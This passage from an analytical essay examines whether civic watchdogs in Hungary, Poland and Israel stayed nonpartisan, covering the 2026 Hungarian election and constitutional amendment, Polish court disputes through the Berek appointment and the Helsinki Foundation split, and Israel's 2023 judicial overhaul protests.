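The partnership with Tisza is harder to defend on those terms. DE helped one competitor in the election decide where to send its people, and Folsz mentions no similar arrangement with any other party. Folsz also writes that the initiative was "seeking to mobilize voters against Fidesz across the country," which describes a campaign. DE did have practical reasons to work with a party. Hungarian law made no provision for citizen observers, which international observers had long criticized, while parties could appoint members to the committees that run polling stations. But DE could have offered its list of high-risk stations to every party, including Fidesz. Fidesz would probably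 have refused, but the offer would still have been evidence of fairness, because a campaign group would have been unlikely to make it.

HCLU and the Helsinki Committee had different roles from DE's, although government supporters may not have noticed the difference. HCLU provided lawyers, and both groups joined four other organizations in assessing the whole election. Daily News Hungary reported that the assessment found "systemic inequalities" in the contest but a largely orderly voting day. In June, András Léderer of the Helsinki Committee appeared with DE's Áron Tímár at a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, advertised as *How Fidesz Lost* (2026). Carnegie advertised lessons about how mobilization across different sectors had affected the result. It is normal for experts to explain elections, but here a watchdog shared a panel on Fidesz's defeat with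 a group that had campaigned against the party, and a Fidesz politician could easily cite that as proof that the two were allies.

The election work was probably worth the harm to the groups' standing, because voters cannot recover a free choice lost on election day, while a watchdog has later chances to show that it is fair. HCLU risked the most because it had a reputation for independence, and it could have offered the same legal help without any link to Tisza's monitors.

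Folsz thinks the operation probably helped Tisza win a two-thirds majority by reducing vote buying, since a few hundred to a few thousand votes decided several districts. A majority that large can rewrite Hungary's constitution, as Fidesz had done. The watchdogs now had to restrain a majority that some of them may have helped to create.

### The 17th amendment

On 22 June 2026 the Tisza government published a draft of the 17th amendment to Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, and gave the public five days to comment. The amendment would remove several senior officials whom Fidesz had put in place. Prime Minister Péter Magyar had promised during the campaign to remove them if they did not resign.

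The Hungarian Helsinki Committee replied on 26 June with its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). It objected to the deadline, arguing that Hungarian law requires at least eight days for public comment, including on constitutional amendments, and asked for an extension to 3 July. It also warned that if the government broke procedural rules, the officials it was removing could use the breach to resist.

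The Committee accepted the removals in principle. Fixed terms protect judges and other independent officials from governments that dislike their decisions, so a government should not normally cut them short. The Committee reasoned that this protection exists to preserve the rule of law and need not cover officials who have helped to dismantle it. It cited the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European states, which took a similar view of Poland. Removals are acceptable only if the government publishes clear reasons, consults widely, avoids disproportionate harm to the people it removes, and lets an independent procedure choose their successors. The general part of the explanation attached to the draft was one sentence long.

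The Committee's positions on individual provisions did not all favor the same side.

| Provision in the draft | The Committee's position | Compared with the draft, for Fidesz |
|---|---|---|
| End President Tamás Sulyok's term | Acceptable if the government gives detailed reasons | About the same |
| Retire Constitutional Court justices at 70, which would end four terms at once | Restore the age limit, but end the terms of all justices chosen without meaningful opposition involvement | Worse |
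| Let judges initiate a recall of the heads of the Kúria (the supreme court) and the national courts office | Reject the recall procedure and replace both heads under new selection rules | Worse |
| Bar anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from running again | Delete | Better |

The Committee's objection to the 12-year limit is the best evidence of its fairness. The limit would have kept many experienced opposition politicians, but hardly anyone from the new governing party, out of the next election. The Committee wrote that this raised the suspicion of a constitutional amendment "for purely political motives," and pointed out that Tisza had promised to end that kind of abuse. A group working for Tisza would have had little reason to defend the careers of Fidesz legislators. The Committee also criticized the new government at a time when it stood to benefit from that government. Four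 days after the Committee submitted its opinion, Parliament abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had named the Committee as part of a hostile network.

A Fidesz voter could point to the two provisions on which the Committee wanted to go further than the government. Its proposal for the Constitutional Court would have removed more justices whom Fidesz had chosen. The Committee argued that the method of selection was an objective test, whereas the age limit would remove some justices and spare others selected the same way. It attached conditions that protected the new opposition, including a real role in choosing the replacements and the right to renominate former justices. These are good arguments, but the voter would have to read several pages to find them, and the headline would be that the Helsinki Committee wanted to remove more Fidesz judges than Tisza did.

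The proposal for the Kúria raises a question of consistency. In 2012 the Fidesz majority used constitutional changes to end the term of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticized its plans for the judiciary. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Baka in a final judgment in 2016, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee was still describing the case as a negative example ten years later. The Committee was now recommending that a constitutional amendment end the term of the Kúria's president, András Zs. Varga. It distinguished Varga's case by how he was appointed. Parliament had changed the law to make his appointment possible, judges' representatives had objected, and he had no experience as an ordinary judge. The cases do differ, since Baka was removed for what he said and nobody had questioned his election. But the Committee's distinction depends on a judgment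 about who took office properly, and future majorities will judge that for themselves.

The Committee seemed aware of this risk. It wanted the government to set out in detail what each official had done wrong, partly to make it harder for a later majority to use the removals as a precedent. It also opposed the recall procedure on nonpartisan grounds. Recall would require the support of two-thirds of judges, and some would stay silent for fear of retaliation, so a court president whom most judges opposed could survive the vote and remain in charge of them.

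The public summary of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The Draft 17th Amendment of the Fundamental Law* described the draft as "sometimes too much, sometimes too little." It criticized the government for including unnecessary changes, such as abolishing independent regulators, while leaving in place provisions that harmed homeless people, asylum seekers and sexual minorities. Human Rights Watch was more critical of the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court, warning on 25 June that they lacked due process safeguards. Two watchdogs with similar values reached different conclusions about the same text, which is some evidence that neither was simply following a political camp.

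The government achieved its main aims. By the end of November it had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), a blog post about whether this was repair or revenge.

### Six months under Tisza

Conditions for civic groups improved quickly. The new authorities abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, and prosecutors dropped all charges against Pride organizers over the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs. Six months after the change of government, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee described "a markedly more open political environment." *A post-Orbán Hungary faces the challenge of rebuilding public trust* (Bienvenu, 2026, in *Le Monde*) reported that civil society felt freer but remained cautious about Magyar.

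*Rebuilding Hungary's Civic Space* (2026), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that independent civic groups need new legal and financial arrangements in order to grow, as well as an end to hostility. Money from a friendly Hungarian government would answer the charge that watchdogs are under foreign control, but it would also give that government influence over the groups that monitor it. HCLU's old rule against state funding looks wiser in this situation than it did when the only alternative was foreign money.

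The Helsinki Committee's other co-chair, Márta Pardavi, saw the problem early. In CIVICUS's *Civil society's role is to ensure democratic restoration is genuine and inclusive*, she said that groups would have to move from resistance to monitoring, and warned of "reform overreach" by the new government. She also said that the groups' transition to partnership must not compromise their role as watchdogs. The Committee has since set up a program to scrutinize the reforms. In *The Turning Point Project (2026–2027)*, it presents the program as a way to make sure that Hungary does not miss its chance of democratic renewal.

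In November 2026, HCLU, the Helsinki Committee and five other groups issued *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*. Article 7 is the European Union's procedure for dealing with a member state that may be breaching the EU's basic values. The groups wrote that the new government's reforms were "far from comprehensive" and that some promised changes had not happened, but they also said that they wanted to support the changes and contribute to a common goal. They had not addressed Orbán's government in that tone, with good reason, since it was not trying to restore the rule of law, but someone who voted for Orbán may notice only the difference in tone.

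There is no good evidence so far that Fidesz voters have changed their minds about either group. The party's share of the vote fell from 54 percent in 2022 to just under 37 percent in 2026, but people can leave Fidesz over prices, hospitals or corruption without thinking any better of the Helsinki Committee. The voters who stayed matter most for the groups' nonpartisan standing, and they have had only a few months to hear the groups criticize Tisza.

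Kapronczay is more hopeful, and told Gultasli that at least one million and perhaps two million Fidesz voters were beginning to realize that the party had misled them. She cited no poll. Fidesz received roughly 2.3 million votes in 2026, so her estimate would mean that about 40 to 85 percent of its voters were reconsidering within months of the election. Even if she is right, those voters may still distrust the groups that Fidesz attacked. Kapronczay proposes a public process modeled on truth and reconciliation commissions, held where people live and in language they use, so that Fidesz voters can help work out what happened. A watchdog that helped run it would also need to let those voters ask what the watchdog itself did, or failed to do, in 2006.

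## Polish groups from the 2015 protests to a government of former allies

Polish watchdogs have had three years to criticize Tusk's coalition, which took office in December 2023, while Hungarian watchdogs have had only a few months to criticize the government that replaced Orbán's. Some of the ministers the Polish groups criticize are former colleagues.

The Polish groups that opposed PiS's court changes differed in their methods and membership. The Committee for the Defence of Democracy (KOD) organized mass marches. Expert watchdogs such as the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the Stefan Batory Foundation relied on legal analysis and appeals to officials. Judges and lawyers had their own organizations, including Iustitia, a judges' association, and Free Courts, which four lawyers founded in 2017.

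### KOD and the opposition parties

Mateusz Kijowski, a computer specialist, started the Committee for the Defense of Democracy (KOD) as a Facebook group in November 2015, a few weeks after the Law and Justice party (PiS) won the parliamentary election. Tens of thousands of people joined within days, and by December KOD was leading marches in defense of the Constitutional Tribunal. It described itself as a citizens' movement that belonged to no party.

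Politicians from Civic Platform (Tusk's party) and smaller opposition parties nevertheless spoke at KOD's marches. In the spring of 2016 KOD formed a coalition with several smaller parties, and in May it marched through Warsaw with the opposition. The city government, which Civic Platform ran, estimated the crowd at 240,000, while the police, who answered to a PiS minister, estimated it at 45,000.

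KOD had good reasons to work with parties. Opposition legislators could challenge laws before the Tribunal, and party branches could bring people to Warsaw from all over the country. But sharing a stage with opposition leaders gave PiS voters reason to doubt that KOD was defending the constitution rather than the opposition. KOD could have addressed that doubt by condemning Civic Platform's improper Tribunal appointments of October 2015, but this was hard to do loudly while appearing with that party's leaders.

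In January 2017 Polish news media published invoices for computer services showing that KOD had paid about 90,000 zlotys (roughly €20,000) to a company owned by Kijowski and his wife. The money came from donations. Kijowski lost the leadership that spring, and prosecutors later charged him over the invoices.

The payments damaged KOD's reputation among its own supporters, who had given the money. They were not evidence for the government's usual accusations that KOD was partisan or under foreign control. A rule against paying leaders' companies, or an outside audit of the kind donors favored in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, might have prevented the problem.

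Expert watchdogs kept more distance from the parties. In July 2016, for example, a team of legal experts at the Batory Foundation appealed to President Andrzej Duda about a new law on the Tribunal. Their appeal, *Apel Zespołu Ekspertów Prawnych przy Fundacji im. Stefana Batorego* (2016), objects that parliament had ignored its critics and contradicted the recommendations it received. A PiS supporter might have rejected the argument, but the experts made it without any party leader alongside them.

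That distance shrank when the groups worked together. KOD signed the December 2017 letter against PiS's court laws alongside the Batory Foundation, Watchdog Poland, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and two protest movements, Citizens of Poland and the All-Poland Women's Strike. As in Hungary, acting together made it easier for the government to present separate organizations as one camp.

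### The 2017 court protests

PiS passed three court laws in July 2017. One would have removed most of the Supreme Court's judges. Another gave parliament control over the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, and the third gave the justice minister more power over the heads of ordinary courts.

Protesters, many carrying candles, gathered in more than 100 towns. Iustitia helped organize vigils outside courts, where politicians had a smaller role than in KOD's marches. Judges could explain the laws with authority, but they were also defending their own positions, and PiS described them as a "caste" protecting its privileges. Poland's constitution forbids judges to belong to parties or engage in public activity incompatible with their independence, so a judge who joined a protest took a greater risk than a KOD volunteer.

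On 24 July Duda vetoed two of the laws and signed the one on ordinary courts. Jakub Jaraczewski, a legal expert at Democracy Reporting International, links the Supreme Court veto to the public outcry. Duda himself cited a conversation with Zofia Romaszewska, an adviser and veteran of the anticommunist opposition, who objected to giving the prosecutor general so much power. Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister and Duda's rival on the right, held that office. The protests probably made a veto more attractive, and Romaszewska gave Duda a reason that conservatives could accept.

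The success was brief, because Duda proposed his own versions of the two laws and parliament passed them in December. He signed them five days after the groups sent their joint letter asking him not to. PiS then filled the judicial council with its supporters, and Poles began to call the judges the council nominated "neo-judges."

Free Courts started by making short videos about the July laws, and its lawyers later represented judges who faced punishment for criticizing the changes. Jaraczewski describes how a new disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court suspended such judges and stripped them of immunity. Work on these cases gave Free Courts and Iustitia detailed knowledge of what PiS had done to the courts, and after the 2023 election the new government wanted people with that knowledge.

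### From the watchdogs into office

Adam Bodnar spent about a decade at the Helsinki Foundation, where he became vice-president. Parliament chose him as ombudsman in 2015, shortly before PiS took power, and he defended citizens' rights against the state until 2021. In *Obywatel PL*, an interview book, he rejects the phrase "illiberal democracy" and calls the Polish system "competitive (plebiscitary) authoritarianism." He won a Senate seat for Tusk's Civic Coalition in October 2023 and became justice minister and prosecutor general two months later. PiS had merged those two offices in 2016, so Bodnar inherited powers that his former colleagues had criticized.

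Waldemar Żurek, a judge from Kraków, replaced Adam Bodnar as justice minister in July 2025. Żurek had been the spokesman of the judicial council until PiS's law cut his term short, and in 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated his rights. Two founders of Free Courts also entered politics. Maria Ejchart became a deputy justice minister, and Michał Wawrykiewicz won a seat in the European Parliament in 2024 on Civic Coalition's list.

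Poland gained from these lawyers' expertise. They had spent years arguing over judicial independence and knew which remedies European courts were likely to accept. Bodnar presented a reform plan in Brussels in early 2024, and that May the European Commission ended the Article 7 procedure it had opened against Poland under PiS. Carrying out the plan was harder. Wojcik (2025) notes that Duda blocked all three laws parliament passed in 2024 to repair the Tribunal and the judicial council, and that the government was slower than expected in drafting other laws.

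To a PiS voter, the appointments seemed to confirm what the party had been saying for eight years. But joining a government after an election does not prove that someone was biased before it. A justice minister who wants to undo PiS's changes needs people who understand them, and many of those people worked for groups that had opposed the changes. European judgments, which did not depend on either man's later career, also supported much of what Bodnar and Żurek had said about the courts. Bodnar and Wawrykiewicz, however, did more than accept expert posts, because they asked people to vote for a party's list.

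A watchdog cannot stop its staff from entering politics, and would lose good people if it tried, but it can decide how soon to take them back. The nine groups that opposed Berek wanted four years to pass between political office and a seat on the Tribunal. If they made former ministers wait a similar time before returning to lead a watchdog, they would show that they apply the principle to themselves.

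### Judging the new government's methods

Tusk's government moved to take over the public media less than a week after taking office in December 2023, when the culture minister dismissed the heads of state television, radio and the national news agency. PiS had turned state television into a party broadcaster, but had also given a separate council the power to appoint and dismiss the managers. The minister used company law to bypass the council. The Helsinki Foundation, whose former vice-president, Bodnar, sat in the cabinet with the minister, agreed that the public media needed to change but said the minister's method raised serious legal doubts.

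Bodnar next turned to the prosecution service. In early 2024 he declared that PiS had improperly brought the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, out of retirement, and that Barski therefore did not validly hold the post. Dismissing a national prosecutor would have required the consent of Duda, a PiS ally. In the Batory Foundation's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), a joint submission to the European Commission, seven groups including the Helsinki Foundation and Free Courts write that "some" saw the move as a way around that requirement, without saying whether they agree.

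Other groups wanted the new prosecutors to act. *Apel o przegląd politycznie motywowanych postępowań prokuratorskich*, a February 2024 appeal published by the LGBT rights organization KPH, called for a review of politically motivated prosecutions under PiS and suggested using civic groups' reports as a starting list of cases. People who had faced such charges had an urgent interest in a review. But the appeal went to officials whose authority was in dispute, and PiS supporters were unlikely to trust a list drawn up by PiS's critics.

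The seven groups were more direct about court presidents, who run individual courts. In July 2025, the month Żurek took office, the ministry began proceedings to dismiss 46 presidents and vice-presidents, and in September it dismissed another 25. The law required approval from the court's board or, failing that, from the judicial council, and in several cases the ministry had neither. The groups reported that those dismissed could not challenge the decision in court. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Poland on this point in *Broda and Bojara*, a case brought by two judges removed by PiS's minister.

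Żurek replied that Ziobro had shaped the court boards to suit himself and that the judicial council was not independent. That may explain why he did not trust their opinions, but not why a dismissed president should have no appeal. The seven groups also criticized his change to the random assignment of cases, which let heads of court departments draw only one judge on a panel at random and choose the other two under rules set by the court's president. The ministry said the change would make courts more efficient, while Żurek's public statements suggested he also wanted to keep neo-judges off some panels.

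Conservative critics found such responses too mild. The Center for Fundamental Rights accuses Tusk's government of "unlawful changes" and describes its supporters as one left-liberal camp. PiS voters could reasonably contrast the street protests of 2017 with the carefully worded legal statements of 2026. The watchdogs could answer that PiS had created the problem and that presidential vetoes had blocked the usual way to fix it. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes agreement between the government and the president on the main judicial questions as virtually impossible. This is a good reason to judge Tusk's overall aims less harshly than those of PiS, but a court president dismissed without a hearing has the same complaint under either government.

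Jaraczewski reports that some judges appointed before PiS's changes had the opposite worry and wanted quick, decisive action against neo-judges, whom they saw as traitors to the profession. Others argued that most neo-judges would have earned their promotions anyway. Legal professionals therefore disagreed about how far the government should go.

### Losing access to former allies

Tusk's coalition became less interested in civic groups once it had power. *The Long Road to Redemocratisation* (2026) collects testimony from Watchdog Poland and OFOP, the national federation of nongovernmental organizations. Its publisher, Civitates, is a fund that supports both groups. Katarzyna Batko-Tołuć of Watchdog Poland recalls an open meeting at the digital ministry in December 2023 that drew about a thousand people. A minister for civil society set up several working groups, but there was little follow-up,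 and Batko-Tołuć now sees "no political interest in our work."

OFOP's president, Karolina Dreszer, describes "big disappointment" with politicians who had been very supportive while in opposition. Her colleague Anna Grudzińska says that before the 2023 election, civic groups prepared a large package of bills and presented it to all the opposition parties. Parliament has not acted on most of the bills. Grudzińska does not mention offering the package to PiS.

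The groups did get some results. Parliament made it quicker and simpler to register a civic organization and dropped costly audit requirements for public benefit organizations. A parliamentary commission now handles cooperation with the sector, which also has channels of communication it lacked under PiS.

How a group acts when it disagrees with the government is better evidence of its independence than whether it loses access, because governments neglect loyal allies too. In 2025 the finance ministry tried to exempt contracts below 10,000 zlotys from a new public register, which would have hidden roughly 70 to 80 percent of local government spending. Watchdog Poland spent months fighting the proposal with a petition, a study of what it would conceal, and an appeal signed by more than 40 organizations (Watchdog Poland, 2026). Parliament removed the threshold. The register launched in July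 2026 and held more than 158,000 contracts a month later.

Watchdog Poland also helps residents get information from their town halls. In Hajnówka, the mayor demanded about €210 from a member of the group who wanted to see two months of invoices, and a court fined the mayor for it. In Ośno Lubuskie, the mayor ignored several requests from a residents' association, then lost 12 appeals in one day. Such cases rarely make the national news, but they let a watchdog apply the same rule to local officials of any party, and residents can see why access to invoices matters whatever they think about the Constitutional Tribunal.

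### Akcja Demokracja and the 2025 election

Akcja Demokracja ("Democracy Action"), a campaign group that took part in the 2017 court protests, faced a much more damaging accusation in May 2025. Shortly before the first round of the presidential election, NASK, a state research institute that monitors online threats, warned that some political ads on Facebook might be foreign-funded. The ads supported Rafał Trzaskowski, the Civic Coalition candidate, and attacked his rivals on the right, including Karol Nawrocki.

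The news site Wirtualna Polska then reported that people connected to Akcja Demokracja had helped make the videos. The group denied financing the ads but said it had helped an outside company, Estratos, find people to appear in them. Trzaskowski's campaign denied any involvement. Nawrocki won the election in June.

The reports linked people at the group to the making of the ads but did not show that the group paid for them or worked with Trzaskowski's staff. That distinction matters for campaign finance law but much less for the group's nonpartisan standing, because even by its own account it had helped with videos that favored one candidate. Estratos was based in Vienna, so the case also raised the issue of foreign money. Other civic groups had no part in the ads, but some of the distrust may have spread to them, as distrust spread from *Nature* to American scientists in Zhang's experiment.

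### The appeal against Maciej Berek

By August 2026 the fight over the Tribunal was deadlocked. The Sejm had elected seven new judges that year, but Nawrocki had refused to swear in four of them, and the chief justice, Święczkowski, would not let those four work. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered the Tribunal to admit them as an interim measure, but Święczkowski ignored the order. One more judge would give the coalition's choices eight of the 15 seats.

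Tusk wanted his former minister Berek to be that judge. On 20 August, nine organizations, including the digital rights group Panoptykon and Watchdog Poland, asked Berek to withdraw. They cited his visible ties to the cabinet and argued that a new majority could not reform the Tribunal by recapturing it, as Notes from Poland reports.

They also held the coalition to its own standard. In 2024 its majority had approved a bill that barred people from joining the Tribunal within four years of holding political office. Duda sent the bill to the Tribunal, which found the provision unconstitutional. The nine groups argued that the Sejm should follow the rule anyway. Tusk's government ignored all the Tribunal's rulings, so he had little basis for citing this one against the groups.

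Civic groups had campaigned for that legislation. In September 2024 Amnesty International's *Apel do prezydenta o podpisanie ustaw o TK* (2024) urged Duda to sign the Tribunal bills and said that dozens of organizations had supported them after broad consultation. At the time this looked like lobbying for the government. Two years later, critics of Berek's candidacy could point to a rule that civic groups had backed before anyone knew whom it would exclude.

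Tusk answered that he knew nobody better prepared than Berek to repair the Tribunal, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish PM backs former minister for constitutional judge* (2026). He also said he understood his partners' doubts and would try to persuade them. Visegrad Insight's *Donald Tusk's Tribunal Gambit* (2026) presents the nomination as part of a struggle with Nawrocki and notes that a week before the vote the government adopted a draft budget with no money for the Tribunal.

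The government's best argument for Berek was that a politically experienced lawyer might be better able to break the deadlock with President Nawrocki and Święczkowski, who were blocking judges the Sejm had elected. But Nawrocki had sworn in three of that year's seven judges, so he would have found it harder to refuse a candidate without ties to the cabinet. Berek's nomination let him object that the Tribunal did not need "another politician," which was close to what the nine groups had written.

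The coalition had acted differently over the judicial council. In May 2026 it followed PiS's 2017 law and let each opposition party choose a member, as I-CONnect's *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* (2026) describes. PiS and the far-right Konfederacja picked two highly controversial judges, one of whom had designed PiS's court changes. The coalition accepted them, partly to avoid giving the president an excuse to undermine the new council.

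Some of Tusk's partners publicly agreed with the nine groups. Anna Maria Żukowska, who led the Left's legislators, said that the coalition was supposed to be different from PiS. When the Sejm elected Berek on 4 September, four coalition members voted against him, including Włodzimierz Czarzasty, the speaker and leader of the Left. Rzeczpospolita's *Maciej Berek wybrany do TK. Co ze ślubowaniem?* (2026) reports that Czarzasty later said his vote was a mistake, and that the rest of the Left's members voted for Berek. Eleven coalition members did not vote, according to Notes from Poland. The appeal may have encouraged some of them to stay away, but it did not change the result.

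Four days later the Helsinki Foundation was in the news for asking Żurek, as prosecutor general, to investigate Julia Przyłębska, who headed the Tribunal under PiS. This request pleased the other side. The right-wing news site wPolityce.pl questioned the timing in its headline, *HFPC uderza zawiadomieniem w byłą prezes TK. Akurat teraz?* (2026). Readers who did not know or remember the Berek appeal could easily take the complaint as proof of bias.

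### The split in the Helsinki Foundation

Berek took his oath in the Sejm on 14 October, without the president. Siedlecka (2026), in *Bitwa o TK. Zmęczenie wojną Święczkowskiego rośnie*, points out that he followed a method the Venice Commission had described a day earlier, which was a strong argument that the oath was valid. Nawrocki rejected it, and Święczkowski refused to let Berek hear cases.

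On 30 October the coalition's judges took control of the Tribunal. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed the leadership by seniority and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy. Riot police kept the two men out of the building. Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026) reports that Święczkowski and Nawrocki called the takeover a "coup d'état." Tusk blamed them for keeping elected judges from their work. The eight judges met on 3 November and decided that eight was a quorum, although the usual quorum is two-thirds of the Tribunal, or ten.

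The Helsinki Foundation's management board objected within a day. It questioned the legal basis for suspending the Tribunal's leaders and warned of a dangerous precedent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *HFPC ostrzega przed niebezpiecznym precedensem. Chodzi o władze TK* (2026). It proposed a constitutional "reset" to resolve the crisis. The board could object to the suspensions and still think that the Sejm had properly elected the eight judges, because a valid seat on a court does not give a judge the power to suspend its chief justice.

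Six of the eight members of the foundation's council, a separate body from the board, resigned over the statement. Hanna Machińska, who had been Bodnar's deputy when he was ombudsman, announced the resignations on 2 November. She said that the legal basis for removing Święczkowski was clear, according to Gazeta.pl's *Kryzys w Helsińskiej Fundacji Praw Człowieka. Chodzi o sprawę TK*. The foundation's president, Maciej Nowicki, stood by the statement and denied that the board had made a mistake, as Rzeczpospolita's *Fala odejść z rady Helsińskiej Fundacji Praw Człowieka* (2026) reports.

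The board's statement is better evidence of independence than the Berek appeal. The nine groups risked little by asking one candidate to step aside, and some of Tusk's own partners were saying the same. A partisan group would have had every reason to wait out the confrontation of 31 October. But the board contradicted the government in the middle of it, on the government's most important issue, and lost three-quarters of the council.

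The six who resigned may have reached an honest legal judgment. They had watched Święczkowski defy an order from the European Court of Human Rights for months, and could see his suspension as enforcement of the law. A PiS voter could still conclude, too hastily, that most of the foundation's senior figures had sided with Tusk. The split also shows how much a watchdog's reputation for fairness depends on a few people, since the foundation might have said the opposite if the council members had been on the board instead.

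Some PiS voters probably heard about the board's criticism, because the right-wing site Niezalezna.pl ran it the same evening under a headline that emphasized the lack of a legal basis (Niezalezna.pl's *Nie tylko brak podstaw prawnych* (2026)). This does not show that these readers now trust the foundation, since a site can quote a longtime opponent when the quotation is useful and attack that opponent again the following week.

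### Distrust of courts and distrust of watchdogs

Polish polls show that confidence in the courts has fallen, but this does not necessarily mean that the groups defending them have lost support. The state pollster CBOS found that 51 percent of Poles had a negative view of the justice system in 2017, 55 percent in 2022 and 61 percent in 2026. Only 21 percent trusted the Constitutional Tribunal in 2024. In a poll published in January 2025, 35 percent thought that the rule of law had got worse under Tusk and 24 percent thought it had improved.

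None of these questions mentions a watchdog. A PiS voter may dislike the courts because Żurek dismissed their presidents, and might also distrust the Helsinki Foundation. A Civic Coalition voter may dislike the courts because neo-judges still sit in them, and might donate to the foundation. Someone who waits four years for a ruling on an inheritance may blame everybody, and may never have heard of the foundation.

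The foundation's statement of 31 October gives pollsters an unusually good opportunity to ask voters about the foundation by name. If PiS voters who know about the statement rate the foundation no better than those who do not, criticizing former allies may improve a watchdog's standing less than the theory predicts.

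## Israeli groups and the 2023 judicial overhaul

The organizers of Israel's 2023 protests mostly kept politicians off the stage, whereas Poland's KOD had marched with opposition parties in 2016. They used the national flag and anthem as their symbols and asked people of all political views to oppose the government's plan for the courts. The protests were the largest in Israel's history, and the government passed only one part of the plan that year. Many government supporters still saw the protesters as people who would not accept losing an election.

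### The plan and the case for it

Yariv Levin, the justice minister, announced the judicial overhaul on 4 January 2023, less than a week after Netanyahu's coalition of right-wing and religious parties took office. At the time, a committee of nine chose the country's judges: three Supreme Court justices, two lawyers from the bar association, two ministers and two members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. A Supreme Court appointment needed seven votes, so any three members could block it. The plan would have given the governing coalition control of the committee.

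Other parts would have limited what judges could do once in office. Sixty-one of the Knesset's 120 members could have overridden a ruling that struck down a law, and Netanyahu's coalition had 64. The Supreme Court would have lost the power to review Basic Laws, which serve in place of a constitution but are passed by the Knesset like any other law. The Knesset could then have protected almost any law from review by calling it a Basic Law. The court could no longer have struck down ministers' decisions as unreasonable, and ministers could have ignored the opinions of government lawyers, which were binding.

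Opponents feared that the overhaul would leave little to restrain a government with a stable majority. Israel's parliament has a single chamber, which the government normally controls. The country has no states or provinces with powers of their own, and it is not subject to the European courts that ruled against Hungary and Poland.

Supporters of the overhaul answered that the judges had upset the balance first. In the 1980s the Supreme Court began letting people challenge government actions without showing they had been harmed, and began overturning decisions that gave too little weight to an important consideration. In 1995 it ruled that it could strike down laws that conflicted with certain Basic Laws, and it has since struck down about two dozen laws or parts of laws.

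The Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative Jerusalem think tank that the government consulted on the legislation, put the argument most simply. In an early 2023 JNS article, *NGOs front and center in the battle over reforming Israel’s legal system*, Kohelet's deputy director, Ran Bar-Yoshafat, says the dispute is about whether the elected Knesset or the unelected justices have the last word. Voters who dislike a law can elect a different Knesset, but they cannot vote out a judge. This argument does not depend on whether the court's rulings were good, so someone on the left could accept it too.

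Its weak point is the assumption that voters will get a fair chance to change the Knesset. A majority that could rewrite election rules without judicial review could make itself harder to vote out. The parties in Netanyahu's coalition had won their 64 seats with slightly less than half the vote.

Bar-Yoshafat admitted that the timing had a "bad smell" because Netanyahu was on trial for corruption, but said that Levin had been working on the subject for 13 years. He also favored a compromise that would win broad agreement.

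### What each group relied on

The Protest Headquarters, which coordinated about 200 groups, could point to the size and spread of the protests. INSS's *The Opposition to the Judicial Overhaul*, a review by an Israeli security research institute, counted 1,816 demonstrations in about 200 places by late September 2023, and about 70 in support of the government. Police put total attendance at more than 7 million and the organizers at more than 10 million, but both totals must count many people more than once. Only 3.2 percent of the demonstrations involved violence. The turnout shows how committed the opponents were, but it is a poor measure of public opinion because people who support a government have less reason to protest.

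Stanford CDDRL's *Inside Israel's Protest Headquarters* summarizes a May 2026 discussion at Stanford University with three founders of the Headquarters. Orni Petruschka, a technology entrepreneur and former fighter pilot, said the money came in roughly equal thirds from crowdfunding, Israeli philanthropists and Jews abroad. Dina Zilber, a former deputy attorney general, credited 150 legal academics who volunteered to explain each bill in plain language. In Carey and colleagues' experiment, explanations of this kind raised Republicans' confidence in elections, but in Israel they came from opponents of the bills. The third founder, Yossi Kucik, had run the prime minister's office under Ehud Barak of the Labor Party, so government supporters could easily find a partisan connection.

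The Movement for Quality Government, an anticorruption watchdog, relied on its record in court and its membership for credibility. JNS calls it the leading petitioner to the High Court of Justice, the Supreme Court's name when it hears challenges to the state. Its founder, the lawyer Eliad Shraga, told JNS that 70,000 members provided 72 percent of its budget of about $3 million, an average of roughly $30 each. Raising most of its money in small gifts from Israelis gives the group a good answer to the charge of foreign control.

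But the Movement also organized a demonstration outside the Knesset that drew at least 60,000 people, which made it a campaigner in a dispute it was likely to litigate. Shraga said the government wanted a "fascist dictatorship." He also rejected a compromise from President Isaac Herzog that most Israelis favored, because "you don't deal with crooks." A lawyer can talk like this and still bring sound cases, but a Likud voter who heard Shraga would have trouble believing that the Movement was judging the government by a neutral rule.

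The Israel Democracy Institute, a research center in Jerusalem, relied on expertise. Its scholars analyzed the bills and its pollsters asked the public about them. It opposed the plan, and its president, Yohanan Plesner, had sat in the Knesset for the centrist party Kadima. But it also published findings that were awkward for the protesters, including a poll in which 93 percent of Arab respondents had not taken part in any protest against the overhaul.

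Reservists and technology workers had a different kind of credibility, based on what they contributed to the country. It was hard to dismiss Brothers in Arms, a group of military veterans, as indifferent to Israel's security. Technology workers came from an industry that produces about half of Israel's exports, so their warnings about investment carried some weight. Unlike research institutes, both groups could also pressure the government by withdrawing what they contributed.

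### A deliberately narrow message

The founders of the Headquarters decided early on to stay nonviolent and to fight specific policies instead of trying to bring down the government. Most protest leaders also avoided discussing the occupation of the West Bank and the unequal position of Arab citizens. Moshe Radman, one of the leaders, called this a real dilemma. He said that to keep a "broad tent," they sometimes held back causes each of them believed in.

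The approach brought in people who disagreed about almost everything else. In the panel survey described earlier, the plan's opponents placed themselves, on average, in the political center. Many of them would have stayed away from a demonstration against the occupation.

The flag did not make the message neutral to the plan's supporters. The Headquarters called the plan a "judicial coup," which was a useful slogan for people who already feared it. But the phrase also implied that anyone who thought elected politicians should choose judges was helping to overthrow the state. A movement that wanted to persuade such people might have used the academics' duller language, though it would probably have drawn smaller crowds.

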